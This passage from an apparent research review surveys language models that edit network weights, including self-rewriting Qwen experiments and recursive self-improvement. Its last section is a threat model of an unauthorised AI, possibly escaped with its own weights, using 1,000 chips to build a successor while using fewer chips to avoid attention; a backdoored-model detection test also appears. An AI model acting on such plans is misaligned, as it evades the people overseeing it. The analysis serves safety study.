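| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

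Astra also used Python to write a network of 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a small board. The network won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size when Astra had no test requests, and 70% to 79% when Astra had 50.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the Atari experiment. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The researchers also made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515. The network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra was not just recalling weights it had seen before. Another group's reinforcement learning reached about 679 on Breakout, which makes Astra's results less impressive compared with trained networks, although that group may have counted points differently.

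Astra seems to have designed a program first and then translated it into weights. Its original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. Some neurons calculate where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network back into ordinary code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations the researchers tested. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tried scored higher when it wrote its strategy as code instead of weights.

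The method did much worse where no simple program exists. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 49.6% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design reaches 96.7%. This weakness would probably matter far more for language, since nobody knows how to write a program with a large language model's abilities.

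A model can combine weights written by a language model with trained ones. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that turns statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into large tables. These tables make up 97% of the new model's stored weights. Kim then used gradient training on 10 billion tokens to produce a network of 103 million weights that uses the tables. Its perplexity was 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a similar network without them. Kim estimates that the tables help about as much as making the network 1.5 times larger.

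### Reading weights, with and without tools

Astra was shown only the weights of four networks that had learned to play games and three image generators that draw shapes, and it correctly named the games and shapes. Maier considers these results weak because there were so few cases. The networks' inputs also had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", which revealed much of the answer. Goedecke showed that three lines of Python can turn the first layer's weights into a picture from which a person could guess most of the games.

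The replication makes the basic result more convincing. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game in every run but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. For three new games, Astra identified where objects appear on the board but mostly failed to identify how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, for instance, it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them.

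Reading language models is harder. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra identified the sabotaged model in all 10 runs when the sabotage ran throughout training and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, but it never found the keyword. The MIT team had asked Astra to pick out a model that flatters its users. Astra failed in all four attempts, and succeeded only after the team let it see which tokens the model attends to in texts Astra chose.

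Matthew Honnibal, who created the language software spaCy, called the MIT post misleading because it groups such tool-free reading with experiments in which Astra ran code. Only three of the eight experiments used raw weights alone. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also argues for treating reading weights directly and analyzing them with code as separate abilities. The Qwen repair required Python and repeated tests, so it resembles a researcher's work more than understanding billions of numbers just by reading them.

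Goedecke makes the related objection that a skilled human researcher could have done everything in the post. Goworek and colleagues reply that an AI doesn't need to be superhuman at this to be useful, because inspecting networks involves a lot of repetitive work. They also cite the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees the results as a sign that Astra is surprisingly good at traditional interpretability research. Both views fit the evidence. An AI that can do this work cheaply and around the clock could still make many more edits than human researchers have time for.

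### Writing task examples into the weights

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four frontier models 16 examples of a task and asked them to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do the task with no examples in its prompt. This is closer to teaching than the Qwen repair was, since that began with thousands of practice problems and an obvious fault. The six tasks were giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, translating into French, doubling a number, and adding 7.

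| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3 | None |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 8,512 |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 4.4 million |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 374,080 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 545,664 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5 | 494 million |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 22 million |

The figures for the edits include only searches that finished. If unfinished searches are included, Opus 5.5's accuracy drops to 80.5%, below that of fine-tuning.

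The frontier models most often began by measuring how examples in the prompt shift the small model's hidden state. They then rewrote a nearly idle neuron, much as fact editing writes a key and a value. The neuron's new incoming weights make it activate on the format of the test prompt, and its outgoing weights add the measured shift to the hidden state. The small model then behaves roughly as if the examples were in its prompt.

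Such an edit depends on the prompt's format. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%, whereas a model with examples in the prompt still scored 89%. In another experiment, they showed Astra four wordings and told it that they would test them, and its average across the four rose from 32% to 78%. On five other wordings, however, the edited models scored only 20.9%, similar to fine-tuned models, while models with examples in the prompt scored 79.9%.

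The editing models also have an advantage over fine-tuning in this comparison, because their training already covered French and the names of capitals. In about half of the searches, they generated extra examples. Fine-tuning on both the original and extra examples gave 88.2% to 90.7%, about level with the edits. When Skianis and Likas limited both methods to the 16 original examples, Gemini's edits reached 85.8% and Astra's 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning. They write that editing "adds legibility, not accuracy".

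Most of these edits made an existing ability easier to use. Without examples, the small model scored close to zero because it usually copied its input, but with examples it could already do all six tasks. Similarly, editing raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 40.8% to 59.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while adding an instruction to reason step by step gave 59.0%.

On two tasks with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Gemini's edits did add ability, though of a very narrow kind. They scored 100.0% at counting the letters in a word and 99.3% at naming its last letter, compared with 85.7% and 68.5% for the original model with 16 examples in the prompt. Gemini had worked out the rule from the spelling of every token in the model's vocabulary and written it into the weights, changing billions of them. With a 14-billion-weight model, Gemini's letter-counting edit scored only 16.2%. Its last-letter edit scored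 99.3% but wrecked the model's ordinary text prediction, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000.

### Installing new behaviour

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that editing can add abilities. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a network's weights and calculate new ones. Claude could check eight candidates per session, and the researchers kept the best one that didn't noticeably harm the network's existing abilities.

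One network that translates commands into actions was trained on "jump" only as a standalone command. Claude's program set the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", and added output weights for the jumping action. Changing these 257 weights raised accuracy on longer commands containing "jump" from 0% to 99.8%. The network could already combine other verbs with the rest of a command, so the program only had to connect "jump" to that ability.

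In another experiment, a network controlled an agent that could walk to a named object but never picked anything up. After seeing eight demonstrations, Claude turned unused neurons into a detector that activates when the named object is directly in front of the agent, and connected it to the pickup action. The agent then succeeded in 98.4% of attempts. When the network was instead trained to imitate the same demonstrations while keeping its old skill, the agent succeeded in at most 1.1%. Li and colleagues wrote down the rule they believed the edit had installed, and it correctly predicted success or failure in all 2,000 test episodes.

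The pickup edit is better evidence of a new ability than the Qwen repair is. The network could already find objects, but it had no working mechanism for recognising when to pick one up. Claude designed one using the demonstrations and its own knowledge.

The programs also improved image recognition. Two programs gave a standard ImageNet network gains of 10.5 and 17.6 percentage points on noisy pictures, after subtracting any loss on clean ones. The best of eight fine-tuning methods gained 8.7 points from the same 64 noisy and 64 clean examples. Programs seem to have the advantage mainly when examples are scarce. In a similar test on a smaller network, fine-tuning caught up once it had 4,096 examples of each kind.

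A program calculates its edit from the weights it reads, so it can also edit other networks. Li and colleagues ran ten programs on five other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. On average, each program kept between 83% and 110% of its original gain. Copying the finished weight changes to these networks gave almost no benefit because corresponding neurons are in different positions in each network, which is also why averaging independently trained networks fails.

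A second edit can also build on a first. After one program made a network more resistant to noise, Claude wrote six alternative programs to help it with low-contrast pictures. They added 5.2 to 14.5 points and left the resistance to noise almost intact. A program designed for the original network did harm because it overwrote neurons that the first edit used.

These networks are small, with at most 11.7 million weights, and none is a general language model. Li and colleagues leave language models to future work, along with programs that create internal representations a network doesn't yet have.

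### Editing without a language model

Yao replaced the language model with a fixed procedure. The procedure runs the model to be edited on practice problems and compares its hidden states during normal reasoning with those during repetitive endings. From this comparison, it calculates a direction that marks repetition and adds that direction to the output weights of the token that ends the model's reasoning. This makes the edited model more likely to stop when it begins to repeat itself. If the edit fails a test on separate problems, the procedure undoes it.

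This raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's MATH-500 score from 9.6% to 29.6%, with answers limited to 1,408 tokens. The 29.6% isn't comparable with the 48.1% after Astra's edit, because the MIT team allowed far longer answers. Yao's edit would also have broken Hu and colleagues' rules, which prohibited changes to the output weights.

Editing the weights helps most when the model can use few tokens. An edited DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights levelled off at about 67% on MATH-500 when limited to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The unedited model scored higher when it was forced to answer just before the limit, but it used more than twice as many tokens.

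Yao also deliberately damaged an image-recognition network and compared ways to repair it. The fixed procedure succeeded in all five trials, and an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in three. The procedure looks only for kinds of faults that its designer anticipated, but for those faults a language model seems unnecessary. Yao did not test a frontier model such as Astra.

A theorem in the same paper helps to explain what edits can and cannot add. If all earlier layers stay fixed, an edited linear layer can only form new weighted sums of the features it receives. Let Y be the desired outputs for a set of examples, and PY the closest outputs that any such weighted sums can produce. The total squared error is then at least

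‖Y − PY‖²

For example, suppose a layer receives two features, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The best weighted sum, including a constant, gives 0.5 in all four cases, so the total squared error is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and no edit to this layer can reduce it. An earlier neuron that outputs b = 1 only when both features are 1 would solve the problem, because the layer could then compute the answer as x + y − 2b. Claude did something similar when it built a detector for objects to pick up. Edits can add abilities that need new features, but someone has to design those features, which is much harder for open-ended reasoning than for a simple game.

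It is also unclear how much a language model helps with editing image generators. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) compares programs by Astra and other models with conventional methods on 24 edits. Programs that Astra wrote in one attempt seemed to do better on new scenes, but only in an exploratory analysis. When the models revised their programs, an automatic score for matching the target description rose, but the advantage on new scenes disappeared. This score can rise even when the picture no longer contains the intended subject.

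*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is the broadest test so far, with 42 tasks on networks of up to 7 billion weights. It found that frontier models can read small networks and write working control networks, but can't yet patch language models. The Qwen repairs seem to contradict this, but looping may be an unusually easy fault to find and fix. The frontier models also couldn't tell an impossible edit from a difficult one, so an AI working alone could spend its whole test budget on an edit that can't work.

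## Models that edit their own weights

GPT-6 Astra edited networks far weaker than itself. To build a more capable successor by editing, an AI would have to improve a model at least as strong as itself, most obviously a copy of itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They report that the model became more accurate at mathematics after editing its own weights, a method they call self-rewriting.

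### How a session works

The same model plays both roles, as the editor and as the network being edited. The editor keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning. A session runs as follows:

1. Qwen answers 256 practice problems in mathematics. It then receives its graded answers, with a summary of how many ran out of tokens or ended in repetition.
2. At each turn, it either runs Python code that reads or replaces weights, or asks to run the network being edited. It has 200 code runs and 20 forward-pass requests.
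3. A request can produce hundreds of answers to practice problems, or return the hidden states for texts that Qwen chooses.
4. At the end, Qwen submits its edit or withdraws it.

The most useful request is a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, let d be the share of the edited version's answers that are right minus the same share for the unedited version. If the edited version gets three of four answers right and the unedited one gets one, d is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For m problems, the test reports

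estimated gain = average of d

standard error = standard deviation of d ÷ √m

Testing both versions of the model on the same problems prevents an edit from looking good just because the edited version got easier ones. Using the same random seeds for both helps less, because their answers start out alike and then diverge.

Qwen can't train itself because the Python session disables gradients and blocks code that computes them, runs an optimizer or loads a model. The session also rejects edits that only multiply a whole matrix by one number, since that would act like a change to the sampling settings. The instructions forbid edits that make the model stop early no matter what problem it is given.

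Qwen had instructions to look at its wrong and unfinished answers first, and its tools included ready-made functions for finding the difference between two groups of hidden states and for removing a direction from a matrix. It still had to choose which answers to compare, which layers to edit and how strongly to edit them.

### Results on new problems

Fan and colleagues tested the edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They chose the problems and the statistical test in advance. The unedited model got 57.2% of the answers right.

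Under the first protocol, Qwen had two sessions on its own weights. In the first, practice answers could also have 16,384 tokens, which made testing slow. Qwen used only seven of its 20 requests before time ran out, and withdrew its edit. The second session limited practice answers to 4,096 tokens, so Qwen could test much more. It found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were right. It first edited late layers, where the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers differed most, but this mostly made the results worse. It then weakened one direction in layer 8 by 5% and submitted the edit. Accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 1.1 points to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain this large would occur about 4% of the time.

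The second protocol added a check before submission. The framework tested the edit on 256 practice problems that Qwen couldn't otherwise use, then showed Qwen the result and let it decide whether to submit. Qwen could also compare up to four edits in one request. The table shows all eight sessions, with gains in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Gain on the check | Gain on held-out problems |
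|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | A measured direction subtracted in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in 1 layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are statistically significant and very unlikely to be luck. The gain from session 1 is not significant.

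The largest gain came from one uniform change. Of Qwen's 64 layers, 48 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and lets it fade a little with each token. The share of the summary that a layer keeps at each step is

share kept = exp(−r × ln(1 + e^(x + b)))

Here x depends on the current token, and the weights set r and b. Session 8 raised b, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. If r is 1, raising x + b from −5 to −4.5 shortens the time the summary takes to fade by half from about 103 tokens to about 63. Qwen's explanation was that faster forgetting would keep its long reasoning from getting stuck.

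The edits from sessions 2 and 8 helped the model finish its answers. The unedited model failed to finish 33.6% of them, compared with 28.8% after session 2's edit and 26.1% after session 8's. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so dividing the accuracy by the share of finished answers shows how often a finished answer was right:

- Unedited: 57.2 ÷ 66.4 = 86%
- Session 2: 61.3 ÷ 71.2 = 86%
- Session 8: 63.8 ÷ 73.9 = 86%

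The edits removed an obstacle to using an ability Qwen already had, as in Astra's repair of the small Qwen model. These figures give no evidence that Qwen got better at mathematics.

A higher token limit might also let the unedited model finish most of its incomplete answers, since only 5.6% of its answers were stuck in a loop. Fan and colleagues did not test limits above 16,384 tokens, so it is unclear how much of the 6.6-point gain would remain. Even if little did, the edited model would need fewer tokens for the same accuracy, and so less compute to run.

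They also did not test these edits outside mathematics or compare them with fine-tuning. Gradient descent can solve a similar problem with tiny edits, such as those in *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) that stop a small model's reasoning loops. The core of the edit changes only four columns of weights and has about the same effect as adding a constant vector to the hidden state.

Self-rewriting doesn't necessarily take less arithmetic than fine-tuning. In the second protocol, one request could produce 128 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. Using all 20 requests this way, with every answer at full length, would generate about 10 million tokens and take 5.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, as much as fine-tuning the same model on 3.5 million tokens. The practical advantage is that self-rewriting needs less memory, because a session has no gradients or optimizer state to store. The sessions with the largest gains each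 took a few hours on one GPU.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to improve a healthy model, it is hard to know whether the editor did badly or there was nothing to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore deliberately damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B by overwriting eight rows of a feed-forward matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. This reduced the copy's accuracy to zero, while noise of 20 or 60 times the spread had done little harm.

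The undamaged Qwen model edited the damaged copy. It could run the copy and read its weights, but was told only that some values had been corrupted. After several failed attempts, it compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. Qwen then capped the weights at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others it had flagged as possibly damaged.

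On 200 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. Qwen had tested the repair only on text, but the repair also raised average accuracy on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

Qwen investigated and found a real fault, which is evidence that it can diagnose a network. But the repair only restored lost ability, and the fault was easy to see once Qwen compared the right numbers. A short script that made the same comparison for every matrix would also have found it. A weakness in a healthy model is unlikely to show up as one enormous outlier.

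### What smaller models did

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller Qwen3.5 models, and none of them improved itself.

- The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. About 90% of its code runs failed, and it called itself "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- The 4-billion-weight model relied on guesses, including random noise. In all 17 of its paired tests, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.
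- The 9-billion-weight model also mostly added noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. The edit it submitted cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

None of the three smaller models repaired a damaged copy of itself either. Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. Unlike the smaller models, the largest measured its hidden states before editing and dropped edits that failed its tests. But the comparison mostly uses one session per model and task, and even the largest model withdrew its edit under the 16,384-token limit that all four sizes shared. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which Fan and colleagues did not try with the smaller models.

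A much smaller model can improve itself if a program runs the experiment for it. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B chose some of its own weights and a simple operation to apply to them, such as multiplying them by a number. A fixed program tested each edit on practice problems and kept it if the model solved more of them. The best model that started from the original weights raised its GSM8K score from 11.8% to 61.0%. On MATH-500, a model with only 16 changed numbers improved from 7.0% to 24.2%. Those numbers control how quickly the first linear-attention layer forgets, so this edit affected the same process as session 8's edit.

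The small model showed little understanding of its edits. It described the edit that produced the 61.0% score as undoing a multiplication by −1.98, but the edit multiplied by that number again. When the program listed the weights by layer, 62% of the model's valid edits were in the first layer listed. One explanation was only "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice problem.

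The program's selection accounted for much of the improvement. In a version that listed the weights in random order, the best self-edited model scored 31.9% on GSM8K, and a search that made random edits reached 32.8%. Self-editing did better on MATH-500, where it reached 17.3% and random search found no improvement with the same number of edits. These scores are the best of many runs. In runs that Ling and colleagues picked before seeing any results, using the list sorted by layer, the average gains were 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly warns that when weights are edited by any method, a higher benchmark score may come from search and not from understanding.

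### Does the model keep getting better?

Over the eight sessions, the accuracy of the model version in use rose from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3% and finally 63.8%. Fan and colleagues write that their model "keeps getting better", but every session started from the original weights, so each new edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. Qwen decided whether to submit an edit by comparing it with the unedited model, not with the version in use.

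The steady rise therefore depends on the order of the sessions. If they had run in reverse, the same rule would have replaced the best edit with the second-best and then the weakest, and accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. Three different results will come in rising order by chance one time in six. The check before submission wouldn't have prevented a decline, because the edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on it. Qwen made eight separate attempts, and the best happened to come last. The average gain was 1.4 points if withdrawn edits count as zero.

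Fan and colleagues did not combine the edits from sessions 2 and 8. Both left fewer answers unfinished, so their gains would probably overlap.

The paper calls its results a first step toward recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself. Fan and colleagues reason that an improved model can be used to edit itself again, and that stronger models may be better at it. They want people to evaluate every version a model makes of itself for safety and approve it before use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a short commentary on the paper, Downes (2026) suggests that it could later be cited as a major turning point. However, Fan and colleagues leave further rounds of editing by an edited model to future work, so they have no direct evidence that the gains from self-edits compound.

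### What a chain of self-edits would have to show

In a chain of self-edits, each session would start from the weights the last one produced, and the model would have to keep improving after the easiest obstacle, unfinished answers, was gone. Even if Qwen3.5-27B finished every answer, it would probably score below 86%, its accuracy on the answers it already finishes, because the problems it leaves unfinished are likely to be harder. To improve further, it would have to get better at mathematics.

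*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement, so accumulated gains alone don't qualify. A direct test is to have the original and edited models each write the next edit, and see whether the edited model does better. Comparing both with random search and fine-tuning would show whether the method is worth its compute.

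*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs to edit its own weights without gradients. In each round, eight separate sessions each produced an edit, and the framework tested all eight on 500 problems that the model never saw. If the best edit improved the score at all, the framework merged it into the weights, and the edited model then wrote the edits for the next round.

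Accuracy on those 500 problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over five rounds, with successive gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. The later gains are hard to distinguish from luck. With four answers to each of 500 problems, the best of eight useless edits could easily appear to gain half a point.

A set of 500 held-out problems gives a fairer measure. The share of correct answers rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Zhang and Li report these scores only for the original and final models, so the first edit alone could account for the whole improvement. Some of the gain may again come from the model finishing more answers within the token limit, which was 16,384 here.

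SelfWrite is modest evidence that self-edits can accumulate. However, the gains didn't grow from round to round, as they might have if each version were a better editor than the last. The search also took a lot of compute. Testing 40 edits on 500 problems, with four answers to each, required 80,000 answers. If every answer reached the token limit, that would be 1.3 billion tokens and about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two days on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The same compute could fine-tune the model on more than 400 million tokens.

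Ling and colleagues also let edits build on one another, and saw a larger gain from a much weaker starting point. Their best MATH-500 score was 22.0% after the first set of rounds. When the selected models continued editing themselves, this rose to 28.4% after four more rounds and 32.2% after another eight. On GSM8K, the best continued model reached 62.2%, only slightly above the 61.0% of the best model that had started afresh. They say that lucky runs keep improving, while typical runs make little further progress.

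Another experiment tested whether it helps to let the edited model propose later edits. In one version, the original model kept proposing the edits, and only the copy that answered problems changed. On average, this worked about as well as letting the edited model take over, so gains could accumulate without the model getting better at proposing edits. This may not apply to larger models, because the small model's proposals depended so little on understanding that it had little editing skill to improve.

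### Models that change themselves through training

In other systems, a model decides how to change itself, but gradient training makes the change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data and chooses training settings, together called a self-edit. Ordinary fine-tuning then calculates the new weights. Zhang and Li point out that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so the improvements don't accumulate. They also describe MASS, in which a model evaluates its own work, trains a LoRA on it and merges the result into its weights. The updated model carries out the next round, but a fixed optimizer still makes every change.

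A model can also add new parts to its network. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for things the network is failing to learn during training and writes small programs that become new layers. Gradient descent trains the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each program. On a collection of classical algorithms, these layers raised accuracy from 33% to 79% on problem sizes between those in the training data. Training the ordinary network for twice as long did not fix its low accuracy on those sizes.

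In a separate experiment, doubleAI let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent modifying itself. With a code layer that reads its hidden states, the model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions have only about 60 problems in total, so the gain is about four more problems solved. Unlike changing existing weights, adding a program can let a network perform a calculation it had no way to perform before, but a higher competition score alone doesn't show that this happened.

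## What a compute-limited AI could build with these methods

An AI acting without authorisation would be limited to the computing power it could get. If it controlled 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, for 90 days, it would have far less computing power than a leading laboratory, but enough to try growing, merging and editing existing weights.

### A budget of 1,000 chips for 90 days

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, include a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

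training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the budget is

1,000 × 7.8 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $4.3 million. That much compute is enough to train a model with 27 billion weights from scratch on 19 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. One of the small language models in the Commission's worked examples, with 1.7 billion weights, took about an eighth as much compute.

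The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 160 times the AI's 90-day budget, and would take 1,000 H100s 40 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the largest known data centre is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilisation, it could use up the AI's budget in under an hour and a half.

Some leading models took much less compute to train than Grok 4. Many of this year's Claude models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov considers a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer training methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, over 30 times the budget.

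These comparisons leave out failed experiments, which also take compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although its training run took less. A compute-limited AI could copy published training recipes, but it wouldn't have enough compute to make many large mistakes.

### What halving the cost would change

If growth halved the compute needed for training, the budget would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training. Grok 4's training run used about 80 times as much. Matching it would take more than seven successive halvings in total, and laboratories could use the same methods. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, so one halving would offset about five months of that growth.

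Halving the compute would matter more for what the AI has to hide. It could finish the same run in 45 days instead of 90, or use 500 chips instead of 1,000, which would be easier to obtain and less likely to attract attention.

The best measured saving from growth at equal loss is a little less than half, and it includes the benefit of another change to the network. Enlarging a downloaded model also takes a lot of further training. If the AI doubled the layers of a model with 27 billion weights, its budget would cover training the larger model on 9.5 trillion more tokens. If the original model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as two of the small models in the Commission's examples were, its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend using at least as much compute after the enlargement as before it, but the AI would have only about half that.

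### Merging and editing on the same budget

Merging takes so little compute that the AI could run a very large search. A search that generates a million answers of 10,000 tokens each with a 27-billion-weight model takes about 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the AI's compute budget would allow about 5,700 of them. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but the AI could still run about 570 searches at a tenth of the efficiency.

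The AI would be more likely to run short of good donors. If it escaped from a laboratory with its own weights, there might be no public models fine-tuned from the same base, so it couldn't merge their skills into itself. It could fine-tune its own donors, since training a 27-billion-weight model on a billion tokens would take about 1/19,000 of its compute budget. But the new skills would come from ordinary training, and merging would only combine them.

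Editing takes even less compute. The more successful self-editing sessions with Qwen3.5-27B took roughly five hours on one chip. At that length, the AI could run more than 430,000 sessions with its budget of 2.16 million chip-hours.

With that many attempts, some useless edits would score well by luck. If a model solves 75% of problems and each edit's luck is independent, the best of 430,000 useless edits would appear to gain about 9 percentage points on a 500-problem test. The AI would have to retest its highest-scoring edits on problems it had not used before.

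| Method | What the budget would cover | What the AI would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Doubling the layers of a 27-billion-weight model and training on 9.5 trillion tokens | Compute |
| Merging | About 5,700 searches with a million long answers each | Compatible donors with new skills |
| Editing | More than 430,000 sessions of five hours on one chip | Useful edits to find, and new test problems |

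### The case for a cheap successor

A compute-limited AI could download the published weights of very capable models and use them as donors or starting points, instead of repeating the training that produced them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that one such model, GLM 5.3, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The 160-fold gap in training compute overstates the AI's disadvantage, because the AI only needs compute to improve the best model it already has.

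A capable AI may also be better than people at finding those improvements. Human researchers have had time to try relatively few edits, while an AI could run hundreds of investigations at once and apply what it learns from one to the next. Claude's programs for editing small image networks already work on other networks of the same design, and one program's gain could be added to another's. More capable models also seem to be better at editing, since only the largest of Fan and colleagues' four Qwen models improved itself. An editor much stronger than today's might find much larger improvements than any published experiment has.

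Gains from different methods could also multiply. If growth made training 1.8 times as efficient, and two unrelated improvements each multiplied efficiency by another 1.3, the combined gain would be 1.8 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 3 times. Cohere's alternating rounds of training and merging show that different methods can at least work together.

Even a small gain might be enough for the AI's purposes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes the task about 8% of the time, while one that succeeds at 97% completes it about 22% of the time. An edit that made answers a fifth shorter without making them worse would let an AI with a fixed number of chips do about 25% more work.

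### The case against

The gains will multiply only if they have different causes, and many of the gains measured so far appear to have the same cause. Editing Qwen models and repeating layers in a small one both helped mainly by getting the models to finish their answers. If one edit already gets a model to finish every answer, a second edit that does the same won't improve it further.

The largest gains came from repairing a model with 0.8 billion weights that usually got stuck in loops, while GPT-6 Astra found little to repair in Qwen3.5-9B. A leading model that is about to become a successor's starting point probably has even fewer faults this easy to fix, although it could also be better at editing weights.

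The gains from merging depend on what the donor models have learned, and public donors vary widely in quality. In Hitit and colleagues' tests, merging twelve of them with the best method gained only about one percentage point. Training better donors would raise the limit on these gains, but would require the AI to do the training it was trying to avoid.

The AI would also have trouble testing a successor better than itself. Suppose the AI can solve 60% of a set of problems and has no answer key, so it grades the successor against its own answers. A perfect successor would score 60% and an exact copy of the AI would score 100%, so the AI would reject the better model.

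This is less of a problem where answers are easier to check than to find. Programs can be run against tests, a proof checker can verify a proof, and published exams come with answers. An AI could therefore measure improvements in programming and mathematics fairly well. Long-term plans and research proposals are much harder to judge, and an AI acting alone would probably want to improve at those too. It might have to assume that a model that had improved at mathematics had also improved at planning.

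Chips building a successor can't run the AI at the same time. At the same utilisation, the whole compute budget could instead generate up to 57 trillion tokens from a 27-billion-weight model. A growth run makes sense only if the successor is worth more than the work the AI could have done with that compute. A few editing sessions use very little compute by comparison, so an AI might reasonably try editing even if it expected most attempts to fail.

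Given the measured results, an AI with this budget could plausibly build a somewhat more efficient copy or a better specialist. Building a successor that rivals the leading laboratories' best models would require much larger gains than any experiment with these methods has shown so far.

### What happens if earlier training carries over

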